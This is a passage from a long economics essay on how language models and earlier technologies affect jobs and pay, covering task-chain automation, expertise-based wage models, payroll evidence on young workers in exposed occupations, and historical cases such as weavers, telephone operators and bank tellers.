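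Pay could therefore peak shortly before machines can do the whole job. A better warning sign is the worker's contribution as a share of output, which falls steadily in the example, from 75 per cent to 50, 25 and finally zero. But this share is much harder to observe than pay.

A firm also has more reason to automate the last task than any earlier one. If a system costs $10 million and takes over one task out of twenty, aleximas argues, the firm still has to employ someone for the other nineteen. If it takes over the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. Exposure scores therefore understate the risk to jobs with few tasks. aleximas compares long-haul truck drivers, whose main task is driving, with management consultants, who have at least seven or eight distinct tasks. A reader pointed out that workers in jobs with many tasks should therefore become more and more valuable until only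 one task is left, and then lose their jobs abruptly.

This argument about incentives is plausible, but the essay's evidence on trucking is of pilot projects and commercial services on limited routes, not of job losses. The number of tasks in a job also depends on who lists them. If motorway driving, city driving and reversing into a loading bay were listed as separate tasks, the truck driver's job would look safer even though the work was the same.

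In theory, total labour income could keep rising even as the economy approaches full automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models this income as roughly the share of tasks that still need people, multiplied by how productive machines and capital make those people. Labour income collapses only if the share shrinks faster than productivity grows. If the share halves and productivity triples every ten years, labour income rises by 50 per cent a decade. But total income can keep rising this way only while some tasks still need people, and its growth doesn't protect any particular occupation.

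### When machines take over neighbouring steps

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, it doesn't matter which tasks are next to each other. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that the order of the work matters a great deal, because people have to check what AI produces. If AI does two steps in a row, it can pass its work from the first to the second, and a person checks only the final result. They call this an AI chain.

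Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI might do the three middle steps as one chain, leaving the data scientist to check only the report. The check takes the same time however many steps come before it, so adding a step to the chain saves the data scientist the work of doing it. But a longer chain is more likely to fail, and then the AI has to start again.

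Suppose that finding the data takes 15 minutes by hand, that each check of AI work takes 20 minutes, and that AI succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time. Taken alone, finding the data is a job for the person, since even checking a perfect AI's work would take longer. But if AI is already doing the analysis and the report, the comparison changes:

- If the data scientist finds the data and AI does the other two steps, the human time is 15 + 20/0.9², or about 40 minutes.
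- If AI does all three steps, the human time is 20/0.9³, or about 27 minutes.

It makes sense to hand the step of finding data to AI even though the data scientist is still faster at it. A forecast based only on whether people or machines are better at each task would get this wrong. In this example, AI should take over the step once its success rate passes about 72 per cent. Small improvements below that threshold don't change who finds the data, but crossing it removes all the human work on the step at once. Demirer and colleagues similarly expect many improvements in AI to have little effect on how firms organise work until one of them makes a longer chain worthwhile.

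Over a longer period, firms can also redesign jobs. A firm that once hired several highly skilled people for different steps might automate most of the steps and employ one person, possibly less skilled, to oversee the whole process. This outlook is less hopeful than Gans and Goldfarb's, because some of the human work between tasks consists of checks and handovers that are no longer needed when consecutive steps are automated together.

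Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining O*NET task lists with Anthropic's data on which tasks people do with AI. They found that the steps AI performs in an occupation's workflow tend to be consecutive. AI performs fewer of the steps it could do when those steps are scattered across the workflow, even after accounting for how many there are. It is also more likely to perform a given kind of step in occupations where it performs the neighbouring steps. This last finding is the most convincing because it compares the same kind of step across occupations, whereas AI's steps could be consecutive simply because neighbouring steps are similar. The study's main weakness is that a language model, rather than people in those occupations, put the steps in order.

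The theory also relies on the final check catching earlier mistakes. But a report based on the wrong data can look sound, and a firm that discovers this may put some of the checks back.

Another reason to automate neighbouring tasks together is that people learn from doing them. *Workflows and Automation* considers groups of tasks in which practice at one makes a worker better at the others. Automating the first few adds little to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. In such jobs, small early gains from AI would be poor evidence that later gains will be small.

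### Why firms may stop short of full automation

Even when a machine could do a whole task, it may be cheaper to leave part of it to people. Li and colleagues base this argument on scaling laws, the regular but diminishing gains in accuracy that AI models get from more data, training and size. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy.

Suppose that a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in wages, and that people must still handle the share of cases the AI cannot. An AI system that leaves them 20 per cent of the work costs $2,000 a year, and each halving of that share quadruples the cost. The table shows the total annual cost, including wages, for one firm that pays for the system alone and for each of 100 firms that share it:

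| Share of work left to people | Cost for one firm alone | Cost for each of 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $22,000 | $20,020 |
| 10% | $18,000 | $10,080 |
| 5% | $37,000 | $5,320 |
| 2.5% | $130,500 | $3,780 |
| 1.25% | $513,250 | $6,370 |

The single firm does best by leaving 10 per cent of the work to people. The firms that share the cost of developing AI do best by leaving 2.5 per cent, which is three-quarters less. Making AI a hundred times cheaper to develop would have the same effect as sharing the cost.

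Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision in 420 tasks across 263 American occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts about how accurate the work has to be. If each firm develops its own system, only about 11 per cent of the labour in these tasks, measured by pay, is worth automating. Most of the saving comes from partial automation. The share worth automating rises sharply if one provider serves the whole economy.

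Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation. This is reasonable for tasks where the last few errors are expensive to remove, but partial automation protects workers less than it seems to. In the paper's results for shared systems, firms that adopt AI usually automate most of the task and leave people only a small part. The estimates also cover only computer vision and assume that firms must pay for extra accuracy. Li and colleagues note that existing general models are already good enough for some tasks, and the rising cost of accuracy is no obstacle to automating those.

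### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A worker whose remaining tasks have become more valuable may not earn more. If anyone can do those tasks, firms have many people to hire from and little reason to raise pay. Autor and Thompson therefore look at how much expertise the remaining tasks require.

In their model, each worker must do all the tasks in an occupation that machines don't do, so only people who can do the hardest of them qualify. If machines take over hard tasks, more people qualify, employment rises and wages fall. If machines take over easy tasks, workers become more productive at the hard ones, which few others can do, so wages rise and employment falls compared with other occupations.

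A task counts as hard or easy relative to the other tasks in the job. Much of the routine work that computers took over from accounting clerks was easy compared with the problem-solving the clerks still did. Inventory clerks lost some of their most demanding work, such as flagging goods priced below the government's support price, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing.

The strict version of the model does not fully explain the decline in accounting clerks, though. Losing an easy task doesn't disqualify anyone who could already do the hard ones, so it should reduce employment only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. The number of clerks fell in absolute terms, so limited demand for bookkeeping probably contributed too.

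### How to measure expertise

Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official job descriptions. They assumed that people use rare, specialised words mostly when a task requires specialised knowledge. They scored each word by how rarely it appears in American school and college reading and how confined it is to particular subjects. "Elasticity" scores as expert because it is uncommon and usually appears in economics, whereas "pernicious" is uncommon but appears in writing on many subjects. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

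They then compared the 1977 descriptions with those from 2018, using a language model's numerical representations of meaning to match tasks that had only been reworded. They counted any 1977 task without a close match as removed, and any 2018 task without one as added. For example, proofreaders' average rose because they no longer had to place the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, while dispatchers' average fell because they no longer rerouted telegraph circuits.

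The measure alone accounts for 32 per cent of the differences in pay between occupations in 1980 and 49 per cent in 2018. But it works badly for managers, whose scores are too low because their descriptions contain vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

For 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, Autor and Thompson estimated

Change in log wage = α + β₁ × (change in expertise) + β₂ × (change in number of tasks) + controls

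and a similar equation for employment. The controls allow for different trends in twelve broad groups of occupations. In both equations, all the changes are per decade:

| Change in the occupation | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations, same number of tasks | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10%, same expertise | +3.3% | +14% |

More tasks go with higher pay and more jobs, as they would if employers wanted more of the work. More expertise also goes with higher pay, but with fewer jobs, as it would if fewer people could do the work. The estimate for jobs is less certain than the one for pay, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 per cent to a fall of 9 per cent. Expertise alone explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in wage growth and 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth.

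These estimates don't show what caused the changes. To get closer to a cause, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977, since computers were most likely to take over routine work. Wages rose faster in occupations where this calculation predicted a gain in expertise and more slowly where it predicted a loss. A forecaster could have made the same calculation in the late 1970s, but only by guessing that routine tasks would be the ones automated.

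For employment, the same test shows almost no effect across all the occupations. A clear negative effect, ten times as large, appears only after Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations whose employment collapsed: telephone operators and the operators of lathes, textile machines and office machines. They justify this by their model's assumption that every occupation has some tasks machines cannot do. But forecasters of replacement most need to predict these collapses. The test also leaves out bank tellers, typists and mail carriers, because all of their 1977 tasks counted as routine, so nothing remained to measure. The evidence on wages is therefore stronger than the evidence on jobs, and it applies mainly to occupations that keep some human work.

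### Right about wages, wrong about jobs

Suppose a forecaster in 1980 had said that computers would be bad for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. By 2018 the results were as follows (the last column assumes that hours per worker stayed the same):

| Occupation | Hourly pay after inflation | Number of jobs | Total pay of the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −31% | −5% |
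| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

The forecast would have been right about jobs but wrong about pay for accounting clerks, and the reverse for inventory clerks. Total pay, which combines the number of jobs with what they pay, would be a misleading measure of how an individual worker fared, since it more than doubled for inventory clerks while each of them earned less per hour.

Forecasters can make the same mistake about a single occupation over time. In Autor and Thompson's model, an occupation's pay rises with each advance in automation until machines take over its last hard task. Pay then drops immediately to the level of unskilled work, and the number of workers jumps because anyone can now do the job. Employment then declines gradually as automation continues. A forecaster who predicted rising pay would be right for years and then suddenly wrong, and one who counted only jobs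 would see growth just as the occupation's skills lost their value.

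## What has happened to jobs that language models can partly do?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have taken on many of the tasks in office work. By mid-2026, the American occupations most exposed to these models had not lost jobs overall, but employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused.

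Forecasts for this period ranged widely. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to track the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. The most exposed group includes accountants, customer service representatives and software developers, and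 the least exposed includes cleaners and plumbers.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Because the young make up less than a tenth of the sample, total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for all occupations.

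The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations, not because those workers left or lost their jobs more often than before. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) similarly found that American unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people take longer to find a new job. By contrast, when AT&T automated its exchanges, many existing operators lost their jobs and did badly afterwards.

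Successive versions of the payroll study reported declines of 13, 16 and 19 per cent. This sequence exaggerates how fast the gap has grown, because the first two figures come from a regression that adjusts for shocks to each firm and the third is the simple comparison above. By that comparison, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

Base pay has hardly changed with a job's exposure to AI. Autor and Thompson's model allows for this if AI removes both easy and hard tasks and the effects on pay cancel out. Employers may also be slow to change salaries. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

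### Interest rates and the timing of the fall

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the fall began too early for AI to have caused it. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before the version of ChatGPT for large companies came out that August.

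They also point out that a general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to young workers. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay about the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with this, advertisements for junior jobs in exposed occupations had not fallen more than those for senior ones.

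The ageing argument explains why the young bear most of a hiring slowdown, but not why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute that difference to interest rates. In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen show in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss what happened to office work in 2022.

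Once they control for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. But the gap kept widening after interest rates stabilised and began to fall, so rates are a weaker explanation for the later decline.

Sweden offers another way to separate the two causes, because its central bank raised rates seven months before ChatGPT appeared. An analysis of Swedish vacancies in ProMarket found little evidence of a ChatGPT effect.

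The pandemic complicates the American figures too. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 came later.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is better if graduates have had trouble since 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of the effect they want to measure.

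The payroll sample is also not representative of the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data, but in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2 points, which is within the margin of error. In professional, information and financial services the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. So the fall in young people's employment in these industries is probably real, and AI is a plausible contributor from 2024 onwards, but 19 per cent is not an estimate of AI's effect on young workers nationally.

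### Why Danish records show no effect

If AI had caused the decline, we would expect it to be larger at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

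The differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the margins of error rule out average effects above 2 per cent. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), also found minimal effects.

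In the update, about 17 per cent of users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. These new tasks are examples of the reinstatement effect, though the survey doesn't show how much labour they require. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other tasks, as Gans and Goldfarb's model assumes. Chatbot users also changed occupation more often, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 points faster than those of other employed workers. But more ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs, so chatbots may not be the cause.

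The Danish result is strong evidence against large early effects within the firms that adopted chatbots, but weaker evidence about the labour market as a whole. About 40 per cent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them anyway, so the study partly compares heavier users with lighter ones. A firm without chatbots might also hire fewer juniors because it is losing customers to rivals that use chatbots, or because it expects to need fewer people soon. Hiring would then fall at firms with and without chatbots, and the comparison would not show the decline. The Danish records also end in the year when the American decline first becomes clear after controlling for firms.

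Later evidence from France is similar. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment did not differ significantly between firms using AI intensively and other firms.

Broader American data show little effect on employment so far. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either in absolute terms or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear sign of an effect on employment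 in October. These results can be consistent with Kaymak's, since unemployment can rise in exposed occupations without rising noticeably among all graduates.

### Three occupations and their forecasts

Translators, customer service agents and software developers all work mainly with text or code, and forecasters expected very different things of them. The table shows Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation from 2013 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of employment from 2023 to 2033:

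| Occupation | Probability of automation | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +2% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | −5% |
| Software developers | 0.04 (applications), 0.13 (systems) | +18% |

Shortly before ChatGPT was released, the Bureau projected that the number of **translators** would grow by 20 per cent between 2021 and 2031. A year later, it projected growth of 4 per cent over the following decade. Employment grew rapidly up to 2018, but fell by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2024. The median pay of employed translators rose from $51,830 in 2019 to $59,440 in 2024, but fell by about 6 per cent after adjusting for inflation.

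Language models can explain only part of this, because machine translation was already good and cheap before 2022. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States with higher and lower use of Google Translate. They estimated in 2025 that, without machine translation, the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. As with telephone operators, growth in the occupation hid much of this effect at first. Official statistics don't count translated words, so it isn't clear whether people are translating less text, or more text in less time.

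In **customer service**, the best evidence on productivity comes from a study of about 5,000 support agents by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. Agents with an assistant that suggested replies resolved about 15 per cent more issues an hour, and the least experienced gained most. If the number of enquiries had stayed the same, the company could have handled them with about 13 per cent fewer agents (1/1.15 = 0.87). Cheaper support may not bring in many more enquiries, since customers usually don't pay for each one and contact a company mainly when something has gone wrong.

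In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. By May 2025 its chief executive had conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company was hiring people again. In ADP's payroll data, employment of young customer service workers has fallen substantially since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on the pay or hours of Danish support staff who used chatbots, but their data end in 2024.

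**Software developers** were expected to be among the safest workers, but employment of young developers has also dropped sharply. AI is only one possible reason. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose, and from 2022 American tax law stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. The wider pattern doesn't depend on developers, though. Excluding all computer occupations only narrows the estimated gap for young workers from 19.3 to 19.0 points.

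Young developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers for a while after ChatGPT appeared. Lower demand for their work would normally slow pay growth, but their average pay could still have risen faster if firms mostly stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors. Meanwhile, GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, recorded nearly a billion sets of changes in 2025, about 25 per cent more than the year before. Demand for software may therefore be elastic, but because AI now writes some of the code, these totals don't show how much more human work firms want.

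### Freelancers felt the change sooner

A client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs, whereas an employer has to dismiss someone or wait for them to leave. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance site Upwork in the months after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers in occupations exposed to language models got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less, compared with freelancers in less exposed ones, and a strong record did not protect them.

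Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found a larger effect on the number of new job posts. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding jobs on a large platform had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for jobs that needed manual skills. The jobs still posted were more complex and paid more, which suggests that clients had mostly stopped paying for the simplest jobs.

Freelance contracts are often for a single task, such as translating a brochure. If AI can do that task, the whole contract disappears, while a salaried translator might spend more time on checking, terminology or clients. Losses on freelance platforms are therefore an early sign that AI can do a task well enough for some buyers, but a poor guide to how many salaried jobs will be lost. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative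 AI. The respondents were members who chose to answer, so the share among all translators may be lower.

### Does it matter whether AI automates a task or assists with it?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate automation from complementary use with data from Anthropic, which had Claude sort conversations by how people worked with it. A conversation counts as automation if someone hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, or keeps pasting in error messages for Claude to fix. It counts as complementary if they refine a draft with Claude or ask it to explain something or check their work.

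Anthropic matched the conversations to the tasks of each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then estimated how employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 varied with each kind of use, allowing for the other kind and for total use. The table gives the difference in growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure:

| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
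|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Only the first two figures for automation and the last two for complementary use are distinguishable from zero, and the very last is only barely so. Later data from Anthropic give similar results for automation, at −8.4 points for the youngest group. The pattern fits the idea that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and complements what they learn from experience. Interest rates don't easily explain it, because there is no obvious reason they would make young workers do worse in jobs where people hand whole tasks to Claude.

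The classification is rough, however. It describes what Claude's users do, and a user who asks for a contract may be a lawyer saving time or a customer trying to avoid hiring one. It is also less reliable for occupations in which people rarely use Claude. General maintenance workers ranked among the highest for complementary use in the first data, probably on the basis of few conversations.

More fundamentally, how a person uses AI does not determine what happens to employment. The customer service assistant was complementary by this definition, since agents wrote the replies and could ignore its suggestions. But it could reduce the number of agents a company needs, or make beginners better value than experienced staff. Researchers have to look at the firm to find out which happens. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) does this with a model that separates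 the growth AI brings to a whole firm from changes in the tasks it leaves to each kind of worker. These roughly correspond to Acemoglu and Restrepo's productivity and displacement effects.

### Which results could change as models improve

The Danish finding of no effect is the most likely to go out of date. It covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which mostly answered questions one at a time and which many firms were still learning to use. AI agents can now carry out long series of steps. If Demirer and colleagues are right about chains of tasks, the effect on jobs could be small for years and then grow quickly.

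Experienced workers' employment has been stable so far, but that could also change. It seems to depend on skills that people learn on the job, and models may eventually match people at these, as computers did at chess. An early sign might be a decline among slightly older workers. In the main ADP sample, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations had already fallen about 7 points behind that in the least exposed. But part of this gap may come from the earlier hiring slowdown, since someone not hired at 24 in 2023 would be 27 by 2026. A decline among people over 35, or a rise in dismissals, would be better evidence that AI had begun to replace experienced staff.

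The fall in hiring of young people could reverse too. Firms may start hiring them again if lower interest rates encourage expansion, or if they find they need juniors to become their future experienced staff. Better models could also make services so cheap that the extra demand creates more work than the models save. This is more plausible for software than for customer support.

Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. But an 11 per cent fall among young workers in exposed occupations is much smaller than the forecast loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The decline would have to accelerate sharply for the forecast to come true.

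## Which features known in advance separate replacement from complementarity?

A forecaster might have used six features to predict whether a machine would replace a group of workers or make them more valuable. The table presents each feature as a yes-or-no question about nine of the best-documented cases. The "remaining task" is the essential work that machines had not yet taken over when the period began.

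| Case | Jobs | Unmet demand at a lower price? | Remaining task stayed with people? | Machines improving at it? | Output cheap to check? | Law or liability required a person? | Process could do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers, 1780–1806 | grew | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Factory weavers, 19th century | grew | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bank tellers, 1970–2010 | grew | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
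| Radiologists, 2016–26 | grew | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Handloom weavers, after 1820 | fell | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Working horses, after 1901 | fell | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Telephone operators, after dialling | fell | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Chess partners, after 2005 | fell | – | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Bank tellers, after 2010 | fell | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

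For horses, "people" means horses, and for chess, "jobs" means the human partner's usefulness. Many of these answers are judgement calls. The table leaves out accounting and inventory clerks, whose jobs and pay moved in opposite directions, and occupations exposed to language models, where the outcome is not yet known.

### How well does each feature sort the cases?

Unmet demand was present in all four cases where jobs grew. But people also wanted more cloth, transport and telephone calls when handloom weavers, horses and operators lost their work, and machines met that demand. Unmet demand therefore correctly classifies five of the eight relevant cases, and it helps workers only if people are still needed to meet it. Even then, Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a technology that makes workers better at some of their tasks can lower their wages if demand for those tasks is inelastic.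 Forecasters can often observe unmet demand, but not the price at which it will run out.

Eight cases are sorted correctly by asking whether people kept the task that the machine left to them. This test fails for bank tellers after 2010, who still did the work that cash machines had left them, but for fewer customers. A forecaster can see which tasks a machine leaves to people today by watching them work, but whether they will keep those tasks is much of what the forecaster is trying to predict. The test's good record is therefore partly circular.

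A machine should be more likely to replace workers when its work is easy to check, because the employer doesn't have to pay someone to redo it. A buyer can inspect cloth, a caller soon notices a wrong number, and a chess game ends with a result, but checking a scan usually means reading it again. Radiologists were also the only workers in the table whom the law required. Ease of checking and the legal requirement each sort six cases correctly, but they give the same prediction in every row, so the table can't show which of them protected radiologists, or whether either did.

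Legal requirements are the easiest feature to observe in advance, although they don't determine how many people employers need. A forecaster can also estimate how hard checking is by timing the checks and finding out how late errors come to light.

Asking whether the process could do without the remaining task correctly separates all nine cases into replacement and complementarity. This is the least trustworthy result in the table, because the question is the easiest one to answer once the outcome is known.

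### How long does complementarity last?

Improvement at the remaining task sorts seven cases correctly. It fails for factory weavers and radiologists, whose numbers grew while machines got better at their work. But a machine can improve for decades before it is good enough to replace anyone, so the rate of improvement matters mainly for when replacement comes. If performance grows at a steady rate g, the time until firms switch is

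T = ln(Q*/Q)/g

Switching to a machine pays once its performance reaches a threshold that depends on workers' wages. Allen's figures for the power loom, 35 passes of the shuttle a minute in 1802 and 70 by about 1820, imply growth of 3.9 per cent a year. At the weavers' actual wages in 1802, switching paid at 33 passes, so the loom was already fast enough. At the wages they earned in 1770, the loom would have needed 70 passes, which would have taken another 18 years to reach. A forecaster therefore has to know the workers' wages as well as the machine's progress.

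Forecasters can sometimes measure that progress in advance. Anyone could count the passes of a loom's shuttle, and chess programs had published ratings. Radiology models had published test results, but these overstated how well the models worked in other hospitals. Tracking the progress of cash machines would not have been enough to predict the later fall in bank teller jobs, which came largely from remote banking.

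Complementarity lasted about forty years for handloom weavers and bank tellers but less than twenty for chess partners, so forecasters have no typical period to apply to a new technology.

Researchers have begun to measure occupations' exposure to AI repeatedly as models improve. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of such measures, describes an index by Dominski and Lee that covers five stages of capability, from narrow machine learning to AI agents. A 10-point increase in an occupation's exposure is associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points, though this doesn't show that AI caused the fall. Forecasters can use such an index to estimate how fast the number of remaining tasks is shrinking.

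### Few cases, famous ones, and hindsight

Nine cases are too few to test six features properly. If we tossed a coin to decide whether each case had each feature, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that at least one feature would sort eight or more of the nine cases correctly. The cases also aren't independent, since three concern weavers and two concern bank tellers.

Hindsight is a bigger problem than luck, because we now know that customers could manage without a bank branch and that chess programs could manage without a human partner. Forecasters' expectations at the time roughly indicate how they would have answered the question about redesign. The mill owners of 1784 were right about weavers for the next two decades, and AT&T's engineers were right about operators. The official projections for tellers were wrong in both periods, Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and Brynjolfsson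 and McAfee were wrong about chess.

If the last column is filled in with these forecasts, the feature sorts only two of six cases correctly. The comparison is rough because the forecasters also considered other factors, such as bank mergers, but it suggests that much of the feature's perfect score comes from knowing the outcome.

Even the split between the two rows for bank tellers depends on hindsight, because a forecaster in 2005 had no reason to divide the record at 2010.

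The cases are also famous mostly because their outcomes surprised people. Few writers discuss telegraph operators or typesetters, whose work disappeared much as one would expect. Looking only at surprising cases makes ordinary predictors seem worse than they are. How routine a job is, for example, predicted American employment fairly well between 2013 and 2018, but it would not have prevented the mistakes about bank tellers.

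### Inventions that automate and inventions that augment

Studies that cover nearly all occupations avoid the bias towards famous cases. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) classifies American patents as automation if they resemble an occupation's tasks. Patents that resemble the occupation's output count as augmentation, because they may improve or extend what those workers offer.

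They took the tasks from the US government's Dictionary of Occupational Titles, using the 1939 edition for 1940 to 1980 and the 1977 edition for 1980 to 2018. They took the output from the tens of thousands of detailed job titles that the Census Bureau lists each decade, such as "Technician, fingernail". They converted the meaning of each patent and description into a set of numbers and used these to measure how close each patent was to each occupation. They kept the closest 15 per cent of matches in each decade and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for nail technicians.

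In simplified form, they then estimated

100 × change in log employment = β₁ × augmentation + β₂ × automation + industry effects + occupation-group effects

Both exposures are logarithms of weighted patent counts. The industry effects absorb everything that happened to a whole industry in a period, so the estimates compare occupations within the same industry. Employment trends might also influence what people invent. To get closer to a cause, Autor and colleagues used only the part of each exposure that breakthroughs two decades earlier could predict. The table converts those estimates into the change in employment per decade when the number of matching patents doubles:

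| What doubles | 1940–2018 | 1940–80 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +2.5% | +3.6% | +1.9% |
| Automation | −2.9% | −1.9% | −3.5% |
| Both | −0.4% | +1.7% | −1.6% |

Inventions that replace work and inventions that complement it have opposite effects on employment, but they tend to affect the same occupations, with a correlation of 0.74 after 1980. A forecaster who only measured how much new technology affected an occupation would therefore learn very little about its future employment.

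The last row also shows how a forecast based on past experience could go wrong. In 1980, someone who knew the estimates for the previous four decades would have expected an occupation with twice as much of both to gain jobs, but it would have lost jobs over the next four. But the earlier automation estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the reversal may be smaller than it looks.

The simpler regressions, which don't use the earlier breakthroughs, account for 53 to 57 per cent of the variation in employment growth. Much of this may come from the industry and occupation-group effects, so the figure doesn't measure how well patents alone predict employment growth. The regressions also use patents from the same four decades as the employment data, which a forecaster at the start of the period could not have seen.

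Individual occupations mostly fit this pattern. Elevator and telegraph operators had much more automation than augmentation between 1940 and 1980. Bookkeepers had more augmentation in those years, and their number grew rapidly, but it fell after 1980 as computers took over routine work. An occupation can therefore move from one group to the other when the inventions change.

Bank tellers, the most famous example of a machine creating jobs, were among the occupations that declined relative to overall employment between 1980 and 2018. Even before the number of tellers fell, it grew more slowly than other employment.

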